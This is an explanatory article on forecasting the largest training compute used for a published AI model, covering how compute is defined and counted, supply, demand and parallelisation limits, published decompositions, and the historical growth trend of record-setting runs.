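# Forecasting the Maximum Compute Used to Train a Published AI System: Supply, Demand and Parallelisability

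## What exactly is being forecast?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current boom in neural networks in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 operations. The highest estimate for any model so far is about 9.4 × 10^26, nearly two billion times as many, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data published that estimate in December 2026, using the AI model database maintained by the research nonprofit Epoch AI. A forecast of the maximum predicts the largest training compute of any publicly known model by some future date.

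Forecasters first worked on the question in this form in 2019, on an AI section of Metaculus, a website that scores people's predictions. Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber ran the project with money from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In *Inviting EA forecasters to AI forecasting platform*, Lagerros (2019) wrote that the project was meant to help AI safety and policy organisations make decisions, and offered prizes of $400 and $200 every two weeks for the best comments. Two questions on the site were about the maximum compute, in petaFLOP/s-days, that any published AI system would have used in training by mid-2019 and by mid-2020.

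At one of the project's online workshops, in 2019, a small group spent about an hour in a shared document on a companion set of questions about whether the record would fail to double, grow eightfold or grow 32-fold over some two-year period before 2024. Before listing what drives the trend and giving probabilities, the participants checked the wording by considering whether a clairvoyant who could see the whole future would still have to ask what the question meant. They found several such ambiguities, and their decisions on how to resolve them can change the compute total by a factor of two, ten or more.

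Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* (2021) continued the question on the main site. It closed to new predictions in March 2025 and is due to resolve at the end of 2030. Its title now refers to any "AI experiment" instead of a published system, so a secret record run would fit only the new wording.

### How a model is trained

A neural network is a very long calculation, nearly all of it multiplication and addition, with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of parameters or more. Training is the search for parameter values that make the output useful.

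In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model text and often other data. Software splits the text into tokens, which are a little shorter than a word on average, and the model predicts each token from those before it. The computer measures how wrong the predictions were, works backwards through the calculation to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It makes one such adjustment after each batch of data. The model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most language models, went through 300,000 adjustments with 25,000 tokens in each batch.

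The reinforcement learning stage follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Running the finished model is called inference and does not count as training.

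Training happens on AI chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which do enormous numbers of multiplications at the same time. Large runs spread the work over many thousands of chips.

The amount of arithmetic follows from the procedure. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards costs about twice as much as the forward calculation, so another four. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out how the database arrives at its figures, therefore uses this rule for language models that read their data once:

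training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations. Some models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only the active parameters count in the formula for those models.

### The units

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations per second. The two look alike on the page, and a good deal of confusion comes from writers who use "FLOPS" for both. A petaFLOP/s is a speed of 10^15 operations per second, and a petaFLOP/s-day is the work done in a day at that speed. Since a day has 86,400 seconds:

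1 petaFLOP/s-day = 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

One petaFLOP/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP is about 10.9 million petaFLOP/s-days.

| System or threshold | FLOP | PetaFLOP/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 5.0 × 10^17 | 0.0058 |
| *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) | 7.0 × 10^18 | 0.081 |
| OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 (2019) | 6.9 × 10^22 | 800 |
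| Threshold in a 2025 US framework | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.16 million |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10^26 | 10.9 million |

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* rounds the petaFLOP/s-day to 10^20 FLOP, as many writers do. Converting GPT-6 Astra's figure that way gives 9.4 million petaFLOP/s-days, about 14 per cent too low. The guide also warns that some software counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, because the chip executes the pair as a single instruction. The usual convention is to count two, so a reader who misses the difference can understate the total by half. The workshop's notes contained a much larger error. One line put AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, at 10 to 25 petaFLOP/s-days, while a comment pasted in elsewhere put it at 28,000, so somebody had evidently dropped a factor of a thousand.

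When the details of a training run are known, there are two ways to calculate its compute, and each can be used to check the other. The first is to count operations, as in the formula above. The second is to multiply number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation, where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. The 2019 question took its unit and method from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which calculated AlexNet's compute both ways. Two GPUs with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, running for five and a half days at an assumed 33 per cent utilisation, gave 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days. Counting the operations gave 0.0054.

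### What counts towards the total

An "experiment" here means the training of one particular system. This was the answer given to a participant who asked whether the term covered a single training run or the whole project to achieve a goal, such as mastering the board game Go. The definition excludes architecture search (automated trials of many network designs) and tuning (trials of different settings). Developers run many such trials before they commit to a final run, so including them would greatly increase the count. One guess in the workshop notes was that a company spending $1 billion on one run might be spending $10 billion on the whole project. At that ratio, counting the whole project would make the figure ten times higher.

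Not every entry on OpenAI's own list meets this rule. The list includes Neural Architecture Search at 22 petaFLOP/s-days, but OpenAI got that figure by adding up the compute used to train 12,800 networks. A single network took about 0.0017 petaFLOP/s-days.

The ruling is less helpful when a developer builds a system by continuing to train an older one. In March 2026 the software company Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, whose Chinese developer had made its parameters public. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes two phases of further training, continued pretraining on data that emphasised code and then large-scale reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), a Cursor employee said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining. If the base model's pretraining is one unit,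 all the pretraining behind Composer 2 comes to about four units, of which Cursor did about three.

Read strictly, Epoch AI's rules could give a third answer for Composer 2, which is one unit. Epoch includes a pretrained base model in the total but records fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model in a distinct phase, in a separate column. Yet Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the same database, defines the total as pretraining plus fine-tuning, which gives four. The launch announcement doesn't help, because it did not mention Kimi, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* points out. Composer 2 is far below the record, but the same problem would affect the record if a leading developer kept training one base model through several releases. A base of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with three extensions of 1 × 10^26 each has a cumulative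 total of 8 × 10^26, although no single stretch of training exceeded 5 × 10^26.

The next difficulty was numerical precision, which is the number of bits (binary digits) used to store each number. Chips calculate faster when numbers have fewer bits. Developers once trained with 32-bit numbers and later moved to 16-bit, and some now use 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers for part of the work. The workshop ruled that any addition or multiplication counts as one operation whatever its precision, and Epoch AI likewise makes no adjustment for precision.

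The record can therefore rise without any extra chips. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov puts the speedup from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic at 2 times on older Nvidia chips and 4.4 times on Nvidia's Rubin chips. A cluster of older chips that performs 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 16 bits would perform 6 × 10^26 at 8 bits, and 1.2 × 10^27 at 4 bits if that doubled the speed again. A Rubin cluster with the same 16-bit total would reach 1.3 × 10^27 at 8 bits. If the workshop had weighted operations by bit length, counting an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter, the older cluster's total would have stayed at 3 × 10^26.

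Training at lower precision is faster, but it raises the FLOP count only if the developer uses the extra speed to train a larger model or train on more data. With the same model and the same tokens, the total is six times parameters times tokens at any precision, and the lower-precision run ends sooner. Developers may also publish totals without stating the precision. When Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10^26 FLOP, Nesov had to guess whether the figure counted 16-bit or 8-bit operations.

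Participants at the workshop had no need to ask whether reinforcement learning counts, because the largest systems at the time were game-playing programs that learned mainly that way. One participant remarked that models trained on fixed examples generally used several orders of magnitude less compute. The question matters now because today's largest models begin with an immense pretraining stage. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^26 for adjusting the model during reinforcement learning. The model must also generate the attempts it learns from. This takes only the forward calculation, which uses two operations per parameter per token, while learning uses six. But if the developer keeps one attempt in four, generating them takes 4 × 2 = 8 operations for every 6 used for learning, which adds 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The total is 5 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining alone,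 8 × 10^26 with the adjustments, and 12 × 10^26 with the generated attempts as well. The same model could therefore be recorded at anywhere from 5.8 million to 13.9 million petaFLOP/s-days, depending on what is counted.

The definition Our World in Data publishes includes the later stages of training, but it allows compute to be counted from either chip-hours or parameter adjustments, and only a count from chip-hours includes the discarded attempts. Anthropic's 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes, citing a later clarification by the company.

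The forecast must also specify which date counts. Training can take months, as with OpenAI Five's ten, so the end of a run and its public announcement can fall on different sides of a deadline. The workshop chose the date of the first public announcement. Our World in Data estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If the record grows at that pace, a six-month gap between the end of training and the announcement about halves the forecast for any given deadline.

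On the reading closest to both the 2019 rulings and current practice, the forecast therefore covers every operation, at any precision, in all the training behind one publicly announced model. This includes its base model and reinforcement learning stage but not the preceding experiments. Any figure will still be approximate. The workshop accepted that an order-of-magnitude estimate would sometimes have to do, and Epoch AI gives 90 per cent intervals of a factor of three either way for its best-supported figures and a factor of about 31 for its most speculative ones.

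### Why the number is wanted, and where it misleads

Regulators like training compute because a developer can calculate it from the plan for a run, before the model exists to be tested. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes a US framework from the same year that proposed requirements for "controlled models" above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the first model over that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and an extrapolation of the trend gave about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Whether a model exceeds the threshold can depend on how training compute is defined. For example, a model with 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning exceeds it only if both stages count.

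The other use is forecasting what AI will be able to do. OpenAI argued that the power of the best models was most likely to track compute per model, rather than chip speed or the size of the biggest data centre. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* compared the trend with the computation needed to simulate a human mind thinking for eighteen years. Such comparisons assume an equally efficient algorithm, as the paper acknowledges, and depend mostly on that assumption.

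A correct forecast of the maximum gives the size of the largest known training run, but algorithms differ so much in efficiency that the most capable model of the day may well be a different one. *Attention Is All You Need* changed the field with 0.081 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, less than the 0.117 that OpenAI calculated for an image classifier already in use at the time. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some Claude models that pushed the frontier of capability in 2026 were each trained with no more than 10^26 FLOP, about a ninth or less of GPT-6 Astra's estimated total.

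## How does the question break into parts?

Before giving their probabilities, the participants in the 2019 workshop split the question into smaller ones, which forecasters call decomposition. Their notes begin with two drivers of the record, economics and parallelisability. Economics covers the supply of compute and the demand for it. Parallelisability is how far developers can split a training run across machines working at the same time without wasting effort. Under parallelisability, the participants wrote only "algorithmic" and "data". A 2022 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, also lists chip supply, money and parallelisation as the three limits.

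Most of the drivers they listed were economic. The longest list was for price-performance, the computing speed or number of operations that a dollar buys. Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, pushes it up. It could be held back because only Intel, TSMC and Samsung were still pursuing the most advanced manufacturing processes of the day, and a new factory cost about $10 billion. Specialised chips might improve it, and so might more competition, since AI chips seemed to sell for much more than they cost to make. One participant, who admitted they were probably biased, expected optical chips to beat Google's TPUs by a factor of 10 to 1,000 within about three years, but seven years later the record training run used Nvidia's electronic chips.

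Willingness to spend depends on what a more expensively trained model is worth to its owner, and on whether progress comes in small steps or a developer must spend $1 billion and wait a year to learn if the run worked. Speed of building covers chip delivery, the time needed to assemble and connect the chips, and whether other work competes for them. The last branch, on counting compute, mostly concerns numerical precision.

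The parallelisability branch names two parts, algorithmic and data, without developing them. A natural reading is that the algorithmic part concerns the order of training steps. Each adjustment to the parameters needs the result of the one before, so extra machines can only help within a step. The data part would then be how many examples a model can usefully process in one step, and whether there are enough of them for a long run.

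The tree also has no branch for how long a run lasts, although the participants knew that OpenAI Five had trained for ten months. Gaps like this are much easier to miss in a list of drivers than in an equation, where the units don't match if a quantity is missing.

### Two ways to calculate the same total

Two equations turn the drivers into a number. Both are identities, which means they hold by definition. The physical identity is the hardware calculation that OpenAI used for AlexNet:

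training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration

The economic identity starts from a budget:

training compute = money spent on the run × operations per dollar

GPT-6 Astra, the current record holder, is a good test of the first. OpenAI said the model came from its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

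The figure of 100,000 in another press report, PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* (2026), is for chips, although the article's text implies server racks. It quotes a post by Nvidia's chief executive about "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72" and adds the words "server racks". But the headline and the statement the article quotes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both refer to GPUs. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million, equal in speed to about 18 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s for all its work in December 2025.

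Nvidia lists a peak speed of 360 petaFLOP/s at 16-bit precision for a GB200 rack, or 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU. It lists the same total for the newer GB300 rack, with a footnote that such figures are "with sparsity unless otherwise noted". Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the numbers because they are zero, and developers don't normally train large models that way. Without sparsity, the peak speed halves to 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU, the figure that SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* lists for the GB200. The two racks have the same 16-bit speed, so it doesn't matter here which one OpenAI used.

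OpenAI has published neither the utilisation nor the duration, so both have to be assumed. With 40 per cent and 110 days, the result is:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × (110 × 86,400 s) ≈ 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP

This is very close to the 9.4 × 10^26 that Our World in Data published from Epoch AI's database. The match is weak evidence, because the result depends only on the product of the two assumptions. Running at 40 per cent of peak for 110 days gives the same total as 30 per cent for 147 days or 50 per cent for 88, each equivalent to 44 days at full speed. But the calculation does show that plausible inputs can produce Epoch AI's estimate.

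Other plausible inputs give very different totals. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes a utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent, based on past runs, and takes 100 days as the starting point for the length of the largest runs. Thompson's *GPT 6* (2026), a commentator's page, guesses that Astra's pretraining alone lasted from about January to July 2026, or some 180 days. The run comes to 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 20 per cent utilisation for 100 days, and to 2.3 × 10^27 at 60 per cent for 180 days. The total could be higher still if OpenAI did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where these chips are twice as fast. Counting operations from the model's parameters and tokens would be a better check. Our World in Data explains that Epoch AI prefers that method where the details are known, because hardware estimates depend on a guess about utilisation.

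### Why the identities must not be multiplied together

The economic identity gives the same total for Astra. The run used 100,000 GPUs for 110 days, or 264 million GPU-hours. If each GPU rented for $3 an hour, a price chosen only for illustration, the run would cost $792 million. A dollar would buy twenty minutes on one GPU, which at 40 per cent utilisation is 1.2 × 10^18 operations. Multiplying the cost by the operations per dollar gives 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP. At $6 an hour, the run would cost twice as much and each dollar would buy half as many operations, so the total would not change.

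Money spent is chips × duration × price, and operations per dollar is speed × utilisation ÷ price, so the price always cancels when they are multiplied. The economic identity is therefore the physical one rearranged, and multiplying the two identities together would give the square of the compute.

Double counting is easier to miss with growth rates than with totals. Multiplying two compute totals gives an answer in FLOP squared, which is clearly wrong, but growth rates have no units to reveal the error. In Epoch AI's projection, investment in the largest cluster grows about threefold a year and chips get about 1.4 times faster. If chip prices rise by a tenth each year, the middle of the projection's range, the tripled investment buys about 2.7 times as many chips. The cluster's speed therefore grows about 3.8-fold a year (2.7 × 1.4). A forecaster who found the growth rates for chip numbers,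 chip speed and budgets in separate places might multiply all three and get more than 11. This would count the budget growth twice, because it already paid for the extra chips, and after three years the forecast would be 27 times too high.

A complication specific to the economic version is that some of the money buys no countable arithmetic. One workshop participant thought that for OpenAI Five, the CPUs that ran the video game had cost about ten times as much as the GPUs that trained the model. Other estimates put the CPU cost for AlphaStar at almost nothing. Operations per dollar can therefore differ greatly between two runs that rent the same GPUs at the same price.

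### Growth rates add in logarithms

Compute is the product of several factors, so growth in each factor multiplies growth in the total. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which shows how much each factor contributed. The comparison below starts with GPT-4 and assumes 40 per cent utilisation for both models. According to Transformer, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The same article quotes Josh You of Epoch AI as saying that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100, which puts the A100's peak at roughly 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

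| Factor | GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 | 100,000 | 4.0 | 0.602 |
| Peak speed (FLOP/s) | 3.3 × 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 7.6 | 0.879 |
| Utilisation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Duration (days) | 95 | 110 | 1.16 | 0.064 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.7 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^26 | 35 | 1.545 |

On these figures, faster chips account for 57 per cent of the growth, more chips for 39 per cent and a longer run for 4 per cent. The last share is the least certain, and would be about 16 per cent if Astra trained for 180 days.

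One of the workshop's participants used the same arithmetic to forecast. Their default assumption was that price-performance and investment would each double every year, giving four doublings, or sixteenfold growth, in two years. That is between the workshop's thresholds of eightfold and 32-fold, so the participant gave a less than 50 per cent chance that two-year growth would fall short of eightfold and a more than 50 per cent chance that it would fall short of 32-fold.

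Another participant pointed out that a better chip raises the level of compute once, so the growth rate stays high only if such improvements keep coming. Suppose a new kind of chip is ten times better and takes five years to spread. It multiplies compute by about 1.6 a year for those five years and adds no further growth afterwards. A forecaster who fits a trend to those five years and extends it for another five is assuming a second breakthrough of the same size.

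The factors also affect one another. Adding chips often lowers utilisation, because they spend more time waiting for each other. If a developer doubles the number of chips and utilisation drops from 40 to 30 per cent, compute rises by half.

### Some parts are ceilings

Supply, demand and parallelisability each limit the size of a training run, so the lowest limit determines its size, not their product. If a developer can pay for 400,000 chips but factories can deliver only 200,000, the run gets 200,000, and doubling the budget adds none. Similarly, chips that cannot usefully join the run add nothing to it, however cheap they are.

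The number of chips in the physical identity is therefore the smallest of several numbers: how many the developer will pay for, how many it can obtain and power, and how many can work together on one model. A forecaster can use the identity to convert each number into total FLOP, then take the lowest total as the forecast.

For example, PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online in OpenAI's next cluster. With Astra's chip speed and the same assumed utilisation and duration, a run on all of them would use 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. Suppose, however, that the site has power for only 300,000 and the training software can coordinate only 200,000. The power limit lowers the total to 2.9 × 10^27, and the software limit lowers it further to 1.9 × 10^27, which is the forecast. More power would not change the forecast, but better software would raise it by up to half, at which point power would become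 the limit.

Demand can be what limits training compute even when the chips already exist. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. The physical identity gives about 325,000 H100s for a 90-day run at 40 per cent utilisation. He told Transformer that tying up around half of the company's GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

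In the first version of Epoch AI's model, investment in the largest cluster reached about $300 billion in 2030 in the middle scenario and $2 trillion in the most aggressive one. Epoch AI judged that the projected training runs would together need an unreasonable amount of electricity, so it cut the figures to $200 billion and $1 trillion. Even then, training in the middle scenario would need about 50 gigawatts, around half of the power Epoch AI expected all the world's AI data centres to have by 2030.

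These ceilings are not fixed. A developer short of grid electricity can pay for its own generators, and high demand leads manufacturers to build more factories, though that takes years. Shortages also raise chip prices, so the same budget buys fewer chips. A forecaster who uses the higher price and also subtracts the missing chips counts the same shortage twice.

Uncertainty about the limits lowers the median forecast for the record. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each of three limits is as likely to be above 5 × 10^27 FLOP as below it. The record can pass that figure only if all three limits are above it, which has a one in eight chance if they are independent. If each limit also has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the median forecast is about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP. Real limits are partly linked, because a boom in AI brings in money, factories and power stations together,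 so the right figure is between 1.9 × 10^27 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

### Other published decompositions

Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) uses a version of the economic identity. It follows a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on when AI might transform the economy. Its formula has three factors:

effective compute = operations per dollar × spending × algorithmic progress

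Effective compute counts later operations for more than earlier ones if better algorithms get more out of them. Cotra modelled each factor as a logistic curve, which grows at a nearly constant rate at first and then levels off. In this model, operations per dollar double every two and a half years and level off by 2100, after a millionfold gain. Spending on one run levels off at 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. Each factor has its own ceiling, with no additional limit on the factors combined.

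For hardware, Heim explains how Cotra arrived at a 144-fold gain over about twenty years. More efficient transistors contribute a factor of 3, and chip designs suited to AI a factor of 6. Three ways of making production cheaper, such as spreading research costs over more years of sales, contribute a factor of 2 each. The combined gain is about 1.28-fold a year, close to the 1.3-fold in Epoch AI's projection.

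A forecast of the record must leave out the third factor, because doubling an algorithm's efficiency doubles the effective compute of a run without changing the number of operations. Heim also treats forecasting algorithmic progress as out of scope. The other two factors are useful, but a forecast based only on them would leave out constraints other than money, such as chip shortages, electricity and the difficulty of using the machines together.

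Epoch AI set out to predict how many models would pass a given compute threshold, and its projection has six inputs. Three of them are needed only for the counting: the total number of notable models, the number close to the record, and the way compute is spread across them. The other three give the largest run itself:

largest run = investment × price-performance × duration

Investment here is the purchase price of the whole cluster, and price-performance is speed per dollar, with utilisation already included. Their product is a speed, so the formula also needs a duration, unlike Heim's. Investment grows about 3-fold a year, price-performance 1.3-fold and duration 1.13-fold at first. Together these give 4.4-fold growth, roughly matching the 4.6-fold trend that the projection is meant to continue. Epoch AI's range for investment in 2030 spans a factor of about 300, while those for hardware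 efficiency and duration span factors of 3 to 10, so anyone forecasting the record should focus mainly on investment.

The projection doesn't model how its inputs affect one another. The researchers acknowledge that heavy investment might speed up chip development, and that faster chip progress might shorten training runs, because developers don't want to train for long on hardware that is going out of date. They also don't model how better algorithms affect investment. Electricity is included only through the check that lowered the investment figures, so anyone who changes those figures has to repeat the check.

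Kumar and Manning work from the top down in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They begin with all the compute used for AI and take shares of it:

largest run = total AI compute × share for training × share of the largest model

"Forecasting the Maximum Compute Used to Train a Published AI System" forecasts that total AI compute will grow about 4.1-fold a year. This figure is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from a detailed forecast by Romeo Dean, and 6.3-fold, from past data, with Dean's estimate given three times the weight. Dean's estimate multiplies yearly growth in the number of chips (1.35-fold), the efficiency of each chip (1.65-fold) and the share of chips used for AI (1.5-fold). Training released models is forecast to take 40 per cent of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The largest model is forecast to take between 5 and 50 per cent of that training compute.

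Starting from the total ensures that the forecast for the largest run never exceeds the compute that exists. The last share is the weak point, because its range of 5 to 50 per cent means a tenfold range in the answer even when the total is known exactly. Past values don't narrow that range much. GPT-3 took 46 per cent of the year's training compute in 2020 and Google's Minerva took 15 per cent in 2022, counting only the models in Epoch AI's database, which leaves out many smaller ones. Kumar and Manning treat the share as a measure of how much a few developers dominate the largest runs. They expect more companies to train at that scale, so for 2025 to 2028 they draw the share at random from a distribution weighted towards the low end of the range.

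A developer's total research spending is a poor guide to that share. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Yet GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. The extra money went largely to experiments.

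A training run's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured against the chips in use or the work those chips could do in a year. Astra's 100,000 GPUs are equal in speed to about 250,000 H100s, or about 14 per cent of what OpenAI was using in December 2025. But a run of 110 days occupies them for less than a third of a year, so it uses only about 4 per cent of the work that OpenAI's chips could do in a year. The share in Kumar and Manning's formula has to be a share of the year's work, because the formula has no separate term for duration.

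None of the three decompositions includes the number of machines that can train one model together. If that number turns out to be the tightest limit on training compute, all three will forecast too high a record, even if their figures for money and chips are accurate.

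## How far does the past trend alone take a forecaster?

An outside view is a forecast based on similar past cases, without a model of their causes. For the largest training run, this means measuring how fast training compute has grown and extending that trend. That takes a few minutes, so a forecast built from chips, budgets and training times is worth the extra work only if it is more accurate.

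Researchers give growth either as a yearly factor or as a doubling time. A doubling time of d months is the same as a yearly factor of 2^(12/d), so doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year.

### How the measured trend changed

The forecasters of 2019 worked with OpenAI's 2018 analysis, which covered systems from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. OpenAI found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. It chose systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. In a later addendum, OpenAI went back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012.

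For *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected data on 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15. To be included, a system had to learn from data, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations or being used in an important product. For systems from 2020 onwards, the researchers relied on their own judgement.

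"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" splits the history at 2010 and late 2015. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. From 2010 it doubled every 5.7 months, or grew 4.3-fold a year. In late 2015, starting with the first AlphaGo, large companies began to train systems with 10 to 100 times more compute than the rest. Within this group, compute doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months, or grew 2.3-fold a year.

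The systems that set records belong to the large-scale group, but the researchers picked that group by eye, then chose a statistical cutoff to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. The distinction could still explain why OpenAI found a much faster rate. Over the period OpenAI studied, the larger sample gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI measured those years about right. But that period included the jump to much bigger budgets, and extending a single trend line from it assumes that compute will keep growing at the same rate.

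Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting a line to the record holders alone because outliers are likely to dominate. When they tried it for 2016 to 2022, they had seven record-setting models, and the 95 per cent interval for the doubling time ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months, which is equivalent to growth of between 1.5-fold and 37-fold a year.

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates. The training compute of notable models, chosen by similar criteria, had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI also examined a sample closer to the record, the models that were among the ten largest when they came out. Their compute grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period, but only 4.2-fold after about 2018. The 4.2-fold figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games; including them lowers it to 3.3-fold. The slope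 hardly changes if Epoch AI takes the top 5 or 15 models instead, so the top ten is a sensible compromise.

Epoch AI recommended 4-fold to 5-fold growth a year as the baseline for forecasts and checked it against known models. Growth at those rates from GPT-3 in May 2020 gives a record of 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the data behind the growth rate included GPT-4, which weakens the test. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found 3.2-fold growth a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the top ten. A forecaster in 2020 with those two rates would have expected a record of between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, a ninefold range.

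The most recent estimate, from Our World in Data, is that training compute has grown 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The sample is 1,102 notable models, but about half have no compute figure, and many of those are among the newest leading models. A training cost of over a million dollars is now one of the criteria for inclusion. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave 4.4-fold for the same series. Adding one year of data barely changes a trend line fitted to sixteen years, so the stability of this figure is little evidence of whether growth slowed in 2026.

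### The record holders

The table lists the main record holders since AlexNet. The first five estimates come from OpenAI's analysis, with AlphaGo Zero's calculated from the 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet. GPT-3's comes from Epoch AI's 2024 article, and the estimates for Megatron-Turing through Grok 4 come from its data on training clusters.

| System | Announced | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of previous row | Months since previous row |
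|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, image classifier | September 2012 | 5.0 × 10^17 | – | – |
| Zeiler and Fergus's image classifier | November 2013 | 5.3 × 10^17 | 1.1 | 14 |
| VGG, image classifier | September 2014 | 8.5 × 10^18 | 16 | 10 |
| Google's neural translation system | September 2016 | 6.9 × 10^21 | 810 | 24 |
| AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind) | October 2017 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 22 | 13 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 2.0 | 31 |
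| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.9 | 17 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.9 | 6 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.4 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 | 9 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7.0 | 14 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.4 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 1.9 | 14 |

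Several smaller steps are missing. Two early versions of AlphaGo held the record between VGG and the translation system, and leaving them out partly explains the 810-fold jump. AlphaGo Master also came out in 2017, and Epoch AI estimates that it and AlphaGo Zero each used more than 10^23 FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. Google's Minerva, the largest model of 2022 by some counts, was PaLM with further training.

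GPT-3's place in the table is doubtful. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov in which GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and they expect most such estimates to be accurate to within a factor of about two. AlphaGo Zero may therefore have held the record for four years, until Megatron-Turing.

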